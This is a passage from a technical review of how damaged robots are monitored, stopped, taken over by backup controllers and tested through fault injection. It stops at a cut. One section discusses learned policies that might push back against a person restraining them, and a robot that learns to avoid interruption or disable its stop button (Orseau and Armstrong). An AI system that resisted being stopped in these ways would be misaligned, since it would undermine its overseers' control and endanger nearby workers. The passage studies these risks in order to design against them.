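The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch any failures. The limit applies to each run separately, so a robot that completes 60 short tasks an hour could still raise three false alarms an hour at an α of 5%. With only 20 calibration runs, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one odd run can set it too high. Seligmann and colleagues calibrated with 20 real runs and warn of this effect.

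The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so the order of the runs doesn't matter. This often isn't true in real workplaces. When Xu and colleagues gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour, some thresholds set under normal conditions flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of these alarms were reasonable.

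*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the problem by training and calibrating SAFE on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions. On a real arm running the model π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. But flagging every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

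Damage also violates the assumption. If a robot keeps operating after losing a motor, its scores may always exceed the old threshold. Setting a new threshold requires successful runs with the same damage, which the robot doesn't have right after an accident.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose a robot develops one fault per 1,000 hours of operation. A monitor checks it once a minute, catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the minutes when nothing is wrong. In 1,000 hours there are 60,000 checks, which produce:

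false alarms ≈ 60,000 × 0.01 = 600

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The monitor is right 99% of the time on a healthy robot, but healthy minutes are so much more common than faults that only about one alarm in 630 is real.

A robot that halts on every alarm would stop about once every 100 minutes. If someone needs five minutes to inspect and restart it, false alarms take up 50 of every 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots would raise about one alarm every minute, and the staff would probably start dismissing them without looking.

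Needless halts are also dangerous for a robot that has to balance. If the warehouse robot kneels at every alarm and falls once in every 1,000 times it kneels, its 600 false alarms per 1,000 hours will cause an average of 0.6 falls, more than half the number of faults there are to detect in that time.

Requiring a second alarm from an unrelated check would cut false alarms from 600 to 6 and still catch about 90% of faults, if the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent. In practice, the same unusual lighting or floor may trigger both checks, so the improvement would be smaller.

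Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured the cost of false alarms in simulated arm tasks. They compared never intervening with a rule that stops on an alarm, resets the scene and tries again. A typical successful attempt cost a tenth as much as a reset. In one setting, stopping a doomed attempt at once saved about 0.23 of a reset, while stopping a good one cost about 1.3. There were 0.16 failures for every success, so the highest affordable rate of false alarms was:

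0.16 × 0.23 / 1.3 ≈ 2.8% of successful attempts

Across the two main settings, even a monitor that caught every failure instantly would have to keep its false-alarm rate below 2.0 to 3.3% to do better than never intervening. Real monitors detect failures later and miss some, so their limits are lower. A simple monitor that watched for lack of movement had a limit of 1.0% in the first setting, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.3%. A monitor modelled on SAFE was tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of runs but reached 26.5% on others. No monitor clearly did better than never intervening in the main settings, although the SAFE-style monitor sometimes did with a weakened policy, including in one case where 34% of attempts failed.

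Many alarms also came too late. In the first setting, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed attempts from many points along the way. They found only 14 attempts with a point from which simply continuing was likely enough to succeed, and the last such point was typically at step 44 of 220. On failed attempts, the movement monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

Errors in this study lead to lost time and resets, not injuries. If a missed fault could crush someone's hand, 600 needless stops might be acceptable for a fixed arm, which can hold still at little risk. The right threshold therefore depends on what the robot does after an alarm, and many more false alarms are tolerable if it slows slightly than if it halts completely.

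### Faults hidden by adaptation

A controller that compensates well for damage can hide it. Suppose a knee needs 60 newton-metres for each step and the controller can command up to 100. If the motor loses a fifth of its strength, the controller can still get 60 by commanding 75, and if the motor loses two fifths, by commanding the full 100. With slightly more wear, the knee can no longer support the step, and the robot may fall without any earlier change in its speed or gait.

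A monitor that measures only walking speed would detect this fault too late. Tracking the motor command would reveal it earlier. When the motor has lost a fifth of its strength, the command is already 1.25 times what a healthy motor would need for the same step, and a maker could have technicians inspect the robot at that point. Motor temperature and differences between the left and right legs can give similar warnings.

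Policies trained on faults make impairment harder to detect, because they infer weak joints internally and compensate without reporting it. Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained a separate network to estimate each joint's remaining strength, so a monitor can record the estimates and raise an alarm if they fall.

Fault-detection thresholds that update themselves can hide a growing fault. If the software recalibrates every week on recent successful runs, slow wear gets counted as normal. Keeping a baseline from when the robot was new avoids this, but harmless aging then causes more false alarms.

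### When the monitor shares the fault

Monitors that use a policy's internal features depend on the same cameras as the policy. Suppose every camera freezes five seconds into a 20-second task. A progress probe that relies entirely on the images would keep estimating that 75% of the task remains, while the expected figure keeps falling. An alarm triggered by a gap of 30 percentage points would sound at 11 seconds, six seconds after the fault. In the wrist-camera freezes that Suh and colleagues studied, the arm's commands had gone wrong within four seconds.

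Torque residuals have a similar weakness. If the elbow sensor reads the wrong angle, the model miscalculates the effect of gravity, and the alarm may flag a healthy motor as faulty. A check on a walking robot's knee is more reliable if it also uses a measurement that doesn't depend on the knee sensor, such as one from an inertial sensor in the trunk.

If the monitor and the policy share a computer, a crash can stop both, leaving nothing to raise an alarm. Designers can avoid this by having the monitor send a regular "healthy" signal to a separate processor, which triggers the fallback if the signal stops. That processor needs its own clock and power supply. Technicians can also test the whole system periodically by feeding it a repeated image and checking that the alarm sounds.

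## How can the right response to a fault be specified?

A monitor's alarm helps only if engineers have already specified what the robot should do next. When a humanoid is falling, there is no time to ask anyone. Engineers also need to specify a response for faults they didn't anticipate.

### Three proposals

The oldest proposal is to halt at any fault unless somebody has shown that continuing is safe. Michael Bearman comes close to this in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today). Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, a maker of wheeled warehouse robots (MarketScale, *Robot safety is a survival skill not a perk*). The kind of error that is often just a nuisance when a chatbot makes something up can kill in a 3,000-pound vehicle. Bearman argues that the system that stops a robot must follow fixed logic that engineers can check,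 and must work even when the navigation software "misreads the environment, loses confidence or fails".

The strength of this position is that halting requires no judgement from a system that may be faulty. But Bearman concedes that two-legged robots fall when they lose power. An independent stop still makes sense for them, but it has to do more than cut the power.

Another proposal is for the robot to compensate for the fault and resume its job. Most research on damage recovery assumes this goal. In work by Cully and colleagues, for example, a damaged six-legged robot found a new gait and kept walking. Few researchers defend this as a rule for machines near people, but there is a safety argument for it. A halted machine can block an ambulance, as Waymo's cars did, and it brings people close to repair it. Many faults also pass quickly, such as a strap hanging over the camera for a second.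 The weakness is that the robot keeps working before anyone has inspected it, and if something else breaks, it will be upright and probably carrying a load.

The remaining proposal is a graded response. In Machine Design, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, argues that a robot should be able to slow down, reroute or pause before anyone resorts to an emergency stop. Fort would profit from demand for such systems. Bivans wants the robot to calculate safety zones as it moves, based on its speed, the floor's friction and the height of its centre of mass. A site-wide controller would slow robots down when an area fills with people. Robots could also warn workers through wearable devices milliseconds before losing balance, though this would give workers almost no extra time beyond the second or so that the fall takes.

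Bivans mainly wants to keep robots productive. A stricter version, in which the robot keeps only the movement it needs to reach a safe state, suits damaged robots better. The warehouse robot would abandon its delivery but keep balancing until it had knelt.

Bearman and Bivans both want safety functions kept separate from navigation, which Bivans says is already common practice. They disagree about how much the safety system should try to interpret. Bivans thinks today's systems assume the worst case too often because they have too little information. But every extra measurement, such as floor friction or crowding, comes from a sensor that can also fail, which favours Bearman's simpler logic wherever a robot can stop without falling.

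### Comparing the harm

A simple rule can decide between the proposals case by case. Continuing is justified on safety grounds only if its expected harm is lower than that of the best available stop:

expected harm = sum of (probability of each outcome × its severity)

Suppose the warehouse robot's head camera has failed but its legs still work. It can cut its power, kneel where it is, or walk slowly 20 metres to the end of the aisle and kneel there, out of everyone's way. The numbers in this example are invented. The robot falling onto a person counts as 100 points of harm. Walking into someone counts as 10, as does someone tripping over the robot while it kneels in the aisle.

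| Event | Chance in an empty aisle | Chance beside a worker |
|---|---|---|
| A fall hits someone | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 |
| The robot falls while kneeling down | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The robot falls during the walk | 5 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| The robot walks into someone | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Someone trips over the robot in the aisle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Over 1,000 such faults beside a worker, kneeling causes 1,000 × (0.001 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.001 × 10), or 40 points of harm. The same calculation for the other cases gives these totals:

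| Response | Harm in an empty aisle | Harm beside a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | 110 | 30,010 |
| Kneel on the spot | 10.1 | 40 |
| Walk to the end of the aisle | 5.5 | 350 |

Walking on does about half as much harm as kneeling in the empty aisle, because it clears the way, but almost nine times as much beside the worker. Without the words "best available" in the rule, someone who wanted to keep robots working could compare walking blind past a worker with a power cut, which would make walking look very safe.

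#### What doubt does to the answer

The robot has just lost the camera that showed it the aisle was empty. If w is the chance that a worker is beside it after all, walking on is better only if:

5.5 × (1 − w) + 350 × w < 10.1 × (1 − w) + 40 × w

This holds only when w is below about 1.5%. A brisk walker covers eight metres in five seconds, so a recent picture of an empty aisle is soon too old to rely on. The robot would need another source of information, such as ceiling cameras.

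The diagnosis may also be wrong. A failing power supply that also powers the legs might have disabled the camera, which would explain why the knee motor fails a few seconds later. Suppose that with such a fault the robot falls in half of its walks and in 5% of its attempts to kneel. In the empty aisle, the harm per 1,000 faults rises to 55 for walking and 15 for kneeling. Kneeling is then better if the chance of a spreading fault exceeds about 10%.

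When in doubt, kneeling is the better choice in both cases because it takes about three seconds, while the walk takes 40 seconds or more, so a mistake has less time to cause harm. But if the doubt concerned the knee itself, standing still on straight legs might be safer, because kneeling puts more load on that joint.

The rule ranks the options but doesn't show that the best one is acceptable. If every response to a likely fault puts the worker in serious danger, the robot shouldn't have been that close. The calculation also needs rates that nobody has published for humanoids. When two options are too close to rank, kneeling is a sensible default because engineers can test a three-second movement more thoroughly than an open-ended walk.

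### A table of permitted responses

A robot can't work all this out in mid-stride. Its engineers can make the comparison in advance and store the results in a table.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) offers a partial model for wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses. Negri heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics. The proposal starts from a list of commands that would be dangerous in some situations, including stopping too late and restarting too soon. In the original design, the robot can only run normally or make an emergency stop. Under the proposal, it may move at no more than 1 metre per second within two metres of a person, and no more than 0.5 metres per second within one metre. If its sensors degrade or its inputs look unfamiliar, it must slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds.

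A robot that slows evenly from 2 metres per second to 0.5 over two seconds covers 2.5 metres, more than the distance to the worker in the aisle. Negri adds a requirement to issue a stop command, usually within 100 milliseconds, after detecting a person within braking distance, but a sensor fault may prevent that detection.

The table below applies the same idea to the two-legged warehouse robot. Its entries are illustrative, and a maker would have to justify each one with tests.

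| Fault | Surroundings | Permitted actions | Speed and time limits | Final state | Who may authorise a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera dead, others cover its view | Nobody within 2 m | Finish this trip, accept no new one | 0.5 m/s, 2 minutes | Seated in a service bay, motors off | Shift supervisor, after a camera test |
| No forward view | Ceiling cameras show an empty aisle | Walk to the end of the aisle and kneel | 0.5 m/s, 45 seconds | Kneeling, motors off | Technician, after repair |
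| No forward view | Worker nearby, or unknown | Kneel on the spot | No steps, 3 seconds | Kneeling, motors off | Technician, after repair |
| Knee motor dead, both feet down | Any | Sink onto the good leg, away from people | No steps, 2 seconds | On the ground, motors off | Technician, after repair and a test walk |
| Knee motor dead in mid-stride | Any | Crouch to soften the fall | 1 second, then cut power | On the ground, motors off | Technician and safety engineer |
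| Unlisted fault or conflicting readings | Any | Kneel on the spot | 3 seconds, then cut power | On the ground, motors off | Technician and safety engineer |

The table treats unknown surroundings as occupied because, in the example, a small chance that a worker was present was enough to reverse the answer. The robot can hold every final state without power. The last row is there because no list of faults is complete. Ten single faults make 45 possible pairs, and few makers will test every pair.

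A real table might need a column for what the robot is carrying. Bearman recalls that in 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not factor in what it was carrying. A humanoid carrying a box of solvent should probably keep hold of it while kneeling, even if dropping it would make balancing easier.

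#### Restarting

Negri's list of dangerous commands includes restarting when the AI has regained confidence but a person is still 0.8 metres away. For the same reason, a robot that is kneeling down shouldn't cancel the movement because its camera starts working again. Otherwise, an intermittent fault could make the robot repeatedly kneel and rise beside someone who thinks it has stopped.

The rule also has to apply to the software that manages the fleet. *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*, a discussion of a program that coordinates robots from different makers, describes how operators usually take a broken robot out of service, give its waiting jobs to other robots, cancel its current task and repair it. They also have to disable its "idle behaviors", because the program can otherwise still send an out-of-service robot off to charge or park, which a technician approaching a damaged humanoid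 wouldn't expect.

### A simple controller that takes over

The limits in the table offer little protection if the policy enforces them on itself. Engineers often use a design called *Simplex*, the best-known form of *runtime assurance*. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its use in aircraft and spacecraft. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a learned policy, normally runs the system. A simpler controller can make the system safe, though perhaps clumsily. A decision module monitors the system and the high-performance controller's commands, and switches to the simpler controller when those commands might lead to danger.

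*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a design is needed because no amount of testing or proof before deployment can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

The decision module has to switch while the backup can still cope. Engineers call the set of states from which the backup is certain to recover its *region of attraction*. For a walking robot, a simplified model gives a rough idea of this region. To come to a halt, the robot has to place its foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

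distance = speed / √(gravity / height of centre of mass)

For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, the square root of gravitational acceleration divided by height is 3.3 per second, so at a walking speed of 1 metre per second it has to step 0.30 metres ahead to stop. If it can step 0.5 metres ahead, the backup can stop it from any speed up to 1.65 metres per second. The decision module must act before the robot exceeds that speed.

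#### A test on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot built for pavement deliveries, which had to stay within one metre of its path. They described the robot's state by its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and calculated which states a simple path-following backup controller would recover from. While the robot drove, the decision module predicted the state that the main controller's current command would lead to, and switched to the backup if that state was outside the recoverable region.

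The backup gave control back once the robot was close enough to its normal course:

xᵀPx ≤ α × c

Here x contains the two errors, and the matrix P combines them into a single measure that shrinks as the backup steers. The constant c sets the boundary of the region where the backup reliably converges. Setting α slightly below 1 keeps the controllers from switching back and forth at that boundary.

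The researchers then corrupted the main controller. In simulation, they reversed its steering for three seconds. Looking one 0.05-second step ahead was enough to keep the robot within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs, but these simulations used the same simplified equations as the safety calculation. The results on the real robot were very different. The table adds up the results for three sets of backup controllers, each tested on three circular paths.

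| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the backup | Safety violations | Greatest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The safety calculation was correct for the equations, but the real robot did not follow them exactly. A longer look-ahead made up for the difference, but it also caused earlier interventions, which leave the main controller less freedom. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average, so computing time was not an obstacle. The design also protected the robot from the mistakes of a controller that had learned by imitation. But a robot with a bent leg will depart from its equations much further than a healthy robot on wheels, and nobody knows in advance how much extra look-ahead it will need.

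The rule for returning control from the backup to the main controller determines whether the system resumes or stops for good. An automatic return suits a brief disturbance, but after permanent damage the main controller would repeat its mistake and the backup would have to take over again. For the faults in the table, the switch to the backup should stay in place until an authorised person resets it.

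#### When the backup has the same fault

Simplex is attractive for robots with learned policies because its safety argument rests on the decision module and the backup controller, so a maker could retrain the policy without repeating that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that make this possible. Damage adds another problem because both controllers share one body, so a fault that affects the main controller can also impair the backup. Jäger and colleagues did not test this case, since they corrupted only the main controller's commands and the backup always had working sensors and wheels.

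The usual defence against faults in software and sensing is to make the two controllers different, as *GURU* notes of digital controls in nuclear plants. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduces the failures they share. A kneeling controller that uses only the joint sensors and an inertial sensor in the trunk would therefore still work if every camera failed.

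This defence doesn't work for the knee, because the robot has only one left knee and both controllers depend on it. Suppose the motor fails in the leg that was about to take the next step. The robot can't catch itself with that leg, so it has to balance on the other foot, whose toes are 12 centimetres ahead of the robot's centre of mass. The highest speed from which it can recover drops from 1.65 metres per second to about 0.4 (0.12 × 3.3). The fault therefore moves a robot walking at 1 metre per second from well inside the recoverable region to far outside it. If the decision module still uses the old region, it will hand control to a backup that cannot keep the robot from falling.

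One remedy is to calculate a separate region for each listed fault. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to do this for each version of their backup, with a state of only two numbers. A humanoid has dozens of joint angles and speeds, so the calculation would be far harder. A remedy that needs less computation is to walk slowly enough near people that the robot could still recover after losing any single joint. In this example, that means staying below 0.4 metres per second. The fourth level of the IEEE study group's scale serves the same purpose.

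Some robots also have a last resort for when every controller has failed. *Security Protection State*, from the robot maker FFTAI's manual, describes a mode for a robot that has lost control, in which all the motors only resist movement for two seconds and then go limp. The fall calculated earlier lasts 1.25 seconds, so the motors would slow the robot all the way down. However, if software calculates the resistance from measured joint speeds, a faulty joint sensor could still interfere with it.

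### Can a robot trained to recover still be stopped?

These designs assume that the robot gives way when a person intervenes, but training for recovery may work against that. Developers often push simulated robots at random so that the policy learns to keep its balance, and reward it for staying upright and matching the requested speed. When a worker grabs the robot's arm to hold it back, the sensors register much the same thing as when the arm snags on a shelf. In both cases, the arm isn't where the command should have put it, and the trunk is moving too slowly. Pushing harder gets the robot back to the requested speed sooner, which earned more reward in training. A policy can therefore resist a person even if nothing in it represents people or being stopped.

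With the torque rule of Gravina and colleagues, a joint held 0.1 radian short of its target produces a torque of 30 newton-metres, so a person gripping the limb 30 centimetres from the joint would have to resist 100 newtons. If the policy reacts by moving the target another 0.1 radian away, the force doubles. Training on weakened motors may make this worse, because the policy learns to compensate for weak motors, and a held joint looks like a joint with a weak motor.

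How far this happens on real robots is unknown. None of the damage-recovery studies discussed earlier tested whether a robot yielded when a person held or pushed it after a fault.

#### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a related problem, in which a robot learns from being stopped. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. A trip outside then earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes from outside more. A robot could also learn to avoid the person or disable the stop button.

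Their solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. While the stop signal is on, the robot chooses its actions like this:

chance of an action = θ × its chance under the stop routine + (1 − θ) × its chance under the robot's own policy

The stop routine might freeze the robot or make it step back from a ledge. During learning, θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if it eventually acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such a robot has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

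Some learning methods already have this property. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how valuable each action is, but they treat the following step differently:

Q-learning estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and we ignore everything after the first box, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often someone shuts the robot down there, because the best next action is still to fetch the box. Sarsa includes the shutdowns, so its value is 0.45. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible by updating it with the action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one the stop routine forced on it.

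These results don't transfer easily to a walking robot. The proofs for both methods assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which it can't do once it has broken a leg. The proofs also need θ to stay below 1 during learning. Under one schedule the paper permits, the robot would still ignore the stop signal in about 7% of its steps after a million steps, which is unacceptable beside a worker, though harmless in a simulation. Orseau and Armstrong also say it is unclear whether all methods, for example policy search, can be made safely interruptible. The actor-critic training that Gravina and colleagues used is a form of policy search.

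The theory also covers only stops that replace the robot's commands. A person holding the robot's arm doesn't change those commands. The policy receives the restraint through its sensors as part of the surroundings, which is the situation Orseau and Armstrong set out to avoid. Their work therefore supports using a stop signal that overrides the policy, but it gives no assurance about physical restraint.

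A policy with fixed weights won't learn from being stopped during deployment, however it was trained, but a robot that keeps adapting can learn from it, for instance while searching for a faster gait.

#### A stop path outside the policy

Because of these gaps, the stop should not depend on what the policy has learned. A relay in the power supply is enough to stop a robot arm, but a humanoid needs a separate controller to disconnect the policy, take over the motors and bring the robot down.

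NVIDIA sells a version of such a path in its Halos system for robots, which Agility is building into Digit's system for detecting people. The stop logic is a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them, and it runs on a processor with its own power and clock. It can stop a robot or change its speed based on images from cameras mounted around the building. A monitor checks those cameras for blockages, lost connections and unusual images. If it finds a problem, the robot falls back on its onboard safety functions.

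The same logic can switch those onboard functions off when the building's cameras show nobody nearby. NVIDIA's example is a forklift that keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. Switching the functions off saves time, but people's safety then depends on AI recognising them in camera images, which Bearman warns against. Falling back on the onboard functions may not help much after a fault in the robot's own sensors. A prudent rule would forbid the system from switching off any protection on a robot with a known fault.

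A separate stop path can still fail. Negri describes a robot that drives on after radio interference blocks an emergency-stop message, because it can't detect that a message is missing. In Negri's design, the robot must acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and the sender repeats the command up to three times if it gets no answer. Missing acknowledgments show the sender that the link has failed, but they don't stop the robot. A regular permission signal would stop it if the robot had to kneel whenever the signal ceased. Negri's proposed system still has to go through a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

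The kneeling controller should also limit its force, or it could fold the knee onto someone's hand as forcefully as the policy would. But a humanoid can't go limp whenever someone pulls on it, because it might land on that person. Ideally, it would keep its balance and let a steady push move it. Developers could reward this behavior in training by including simulated people who hold on to the robot and pull. They would then have to measure how hard the real robot pulls back.

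### When someone withdraws permission

People also stop robots that are working properly, such as when a supervisor cancels a delivery or a site controller closes an aisle. In the article *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that companies should plan for this by defining approved exit states. Unlike a computer transaction, a physical action can't be undone partway through, so an abrupt stop may create a danger. If the warehouse robot has pushed a 15 kg box halfway onto a shelf when its permission ends, freezing leaves the box on the edge. An approved exit might let the robot finish placing the box and then stand back.

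Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Standards for packaging machines and batch processes may already define some exits, but companies should check that these cover their robots. They should also record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels another 10 centimetres for each tenth of a second of delay.

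The proposal partly fills a gap left by Orseau and Armstrong. They noted that a robot that knows in advance about an interruption should prepare its current task for it, and that this might need a completely different solution. With planned exits, engineers decide how the task should end, so the robot doesn't have to learn this.

An exit plan can fail if it relies on a broken part. A robot with a failed knee motor can't put the box down and stand back, so each exit needs an alternative for the faults most likely to rule it out. The fault table can supply these alternatives if a detected fault automatically ends the robot's permission to do the task and limits it to the movements in the matching row. The robot then never has to judge whether its delivery is still worth finishing.

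## How can behaviour after a fault be tested?

A table of permitted responses is useful only if the robot can carry them out with the part broken. Engineers test this by breaking robots on purpose, mostly in simulation. For instance, they might disable a humanoid's knee motor and check whether it can lower itself onto its good leg within two seconds.

### Building a test campaign

A fault-injection campaign starts with lists of faults, their start times, tasks and surroundings. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) describe FailBench, a simulator for household robots with a list of 19 faults. Seven affect motors and joints, six affect sensors, and the rest affect the gripper or the power supply. Some, such as a locked joint, begin instantly, while others, such as a growing sensor bias, develop gradually. Each can be minor, moderate, severe or critical, and can be temporary,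 lasting a set time, or permanent.

For a walking robot, it makes sense to time the fault by the phase of the stride. A knee that loses power while bearing weight folds at once, but the same fault in a raised leg matters only when the foot comes down.

Suppose the engineers choose 20 faults, 10 onset times, 15 tasks and 5 settings, such as a dry floor, a wet floor, a ramp, an empty aisle and a crowded one:

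20 × 10 × 15 × 5 = 15,000 cases

If each case takes five minutes, one real robot would need 1,250 hours to run all 15,000 once. Since the same fault doesn't always have the same result, the engineers might want to run each case 20 times, which would take almost three years of continuous testing. Testing pairs of faults that begin together would add 142,500 cases.

### Cutting the list

Engineers can shorten the list with hazard analysis. They start with a harmful event, such as the robot falling onto a worker, and ask which faults could cause it, and when. Several wiring faults may all cut power to the knee, so one test can cover them. If the analysis reduces the 20 faults to 8 distinct effects, the 10 onset times to 4 and the 15 tasks to 6, then 960 cases remain. The analysis may be wrong, so a random sample of the discarded cases is also worth testing.

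*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work for simulated robot arms. It tested two policies on six tasks with eight kinds of disturbance, including delayed arm commands, a wrong gripper command and a garbled instruction. That gives 96 possible combinations, and 74 remained after the software removed those that made no sense, such as letting go too early during a handover in a task that has no handover. The software also rejects settings the simulator can't run and removes duplicates.

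After each run, the software checks whether the disturbance took effect. Without this check, a robot could appear to pass a test that delayed commands to an arm that was standing still, where the delay would have no effect. The software obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations.

The method covered more kinds of case than competing methods, but it put the policies into dangerous situations at about the same rate as random sampling from valid cases. A targeted search is meant to raise that rate by using earlier results to choose the next test. If a robot nearly fell when its knee failed 0.3 seconds into a step, the search would next test failures at 0.25 and 0.35 seconds. Tian and colleagues chose instead to fix the whole sequence of tests in advance, so that others could replay it and compare results.

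A search finds weaknesses sooner, but its results don't give a failure rate. If a robot falls in 40 of 100 trials that the search picked for being dangerous, that doesn't mean 40% of faults cause falls. To estimate the rate, engineers need a separate random sample in which each kind of case is about as common as in real work.

### What to record

Task success says little about a damaged robot's safety. These measures say more:

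| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to a safe state | From the start of the fault, so that slow detection counts against the robot |
| Distance travelled after the fault | To the furthest point any part of the robot reaches |
| Contact force | Both the peak and the duration, because a blow and a long squeeze injure differently |
| Dropped loads | What fell, from what height, and what was underneath |
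| Direction of fall | Relative to the nearest person |
| Needless stops | In trials without a fault, which the campaign has to include |
| Response to a stop command | Delay and resisting force, with the command given at random moments during recovery |

Even counting violations requires care. *Alpha* (2026) describes a simulator for robot arms that checks contact forces and workspace limits 240 times a second. An arm that leans on a table for one second could therefore register 240 violations, so the software merges readings from one continuous contact into a single incident.

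Tian and colleagues recorded task success and safety separately, and found 82 runs in which the robot completed its task but committed a safety violation. In one example, an arm released an object before the receiving arm was ready, yet the handover still counted as a success.

### One scale for halting and continuing

To compare halting with continuing after a fault, researchers need to measure both by the harm they cause and record lost work separately. If they instead score a halt by whether the robot stopped and a continued task by whether the robot finished, both could score 100%, and the scores wouldn't show which response was better. MAIL-Bench would give every halt a zero for the unfinished task, which doesn't allow a fair comparison either.

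The trials also have to run for the same length of time, and long enough to include delayed harm. A worker might trip over a kneeling robot ten minutes after it stops, or a second motor might overheat on the way back from delivering a box. In simulation, engineers can save the state of the world at the instant of the fault and run it forward twice, once with the robot halting and once with it continuing. Any difference in outcome then comes from the robot's response rather than its starting position.

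Nguyen and colleagues calculated expected harm, again as probability times severity, for a simulated arm that might drop the object it was carrying across a table. Vulnerable things on the table had a severity of 10 and ordinary ones a severity of 2. To estimate the chance of a hit, they looked at the scene from above:

chance of a hit = overlap ÷ area of the carried object, or overlap ÷ area of the thing below, whichever is larger

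Suppose a box with a base of 100 square centimetres overlaps 20 of the 40 square centimetres that a glass takes up. The overlap is 0.2 of the box's base and 0.5 of the glass's area. The chance is therefore 0.5, and with a severity of 10 the expected harm is 5.

They added up the predicted harm along four routes, then simulated each route 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop.

| Route | Predicted harm | Average harm in simulation |
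|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest and most harmful routes, but it rated route 1 slightly safer than route 3, even though route 1 did eight times as much harm. The averages rest on only about 15 drops per route, so luck may explain some of this mismatch. The formula also assumes that objects fall straight down, while an object dropped by a moving arm keeps some of the arm's speed and may bounce or roll after landing. So a quick geometric estimate is good for planning a route but can't replace the trials.

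Severity numbers are a matter of judgement, so testers should publish the raw counts from a campaign and let others apply their own severity numbers. If halting does less harm whether a fall onto a person counts as 10 points or 1,000, people don't need to agree on the exact figure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial has a probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

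(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as about 0.1%.

By this standard, most hardware results on damaged robots are weak evidence of safety. When Zhong and colleagues weakened a motor in their four-legged robot, it stayed up in all 20 trials at the lowest table, which is compatible with a fall rate of up to 14%. The 3/n rule gives 15%, a slight overestimate because there were so few trials. A single harmful event raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

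The trials have to be independent. The results of 300 trials with one robot on one floor may reflect that floor more than the product, and ten robots with 30 trials each would be better evidence. Repeating a simulation with the same random seed adds no new evidence.

A low average can also hide a dangerous case. If the engineers run all 15,000 cases once and see no harm, the average rate is below 0.02%. But a combination of fault, moment, task and setting that injures someone half the time has an even chance of causing no harm in its single trial. Showing a rate below 1% for every case separately would take 4.5 million clean trials.

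### Three million hours

The same rule applies to operating time. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by operation alone, a robot's maker needs about three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for a single robot running continuously. A fleet of 100, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take five years, and any software update that might affect safety would restart the count.

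Most of those hours would reveal nothing about faults. If a robot develops one fault per 1,000 hours, three million hours contain about 3,000 faults. Engineers can inject 3,000 faults directly, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. If none of them leads to harm, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 faults is harmful, so:

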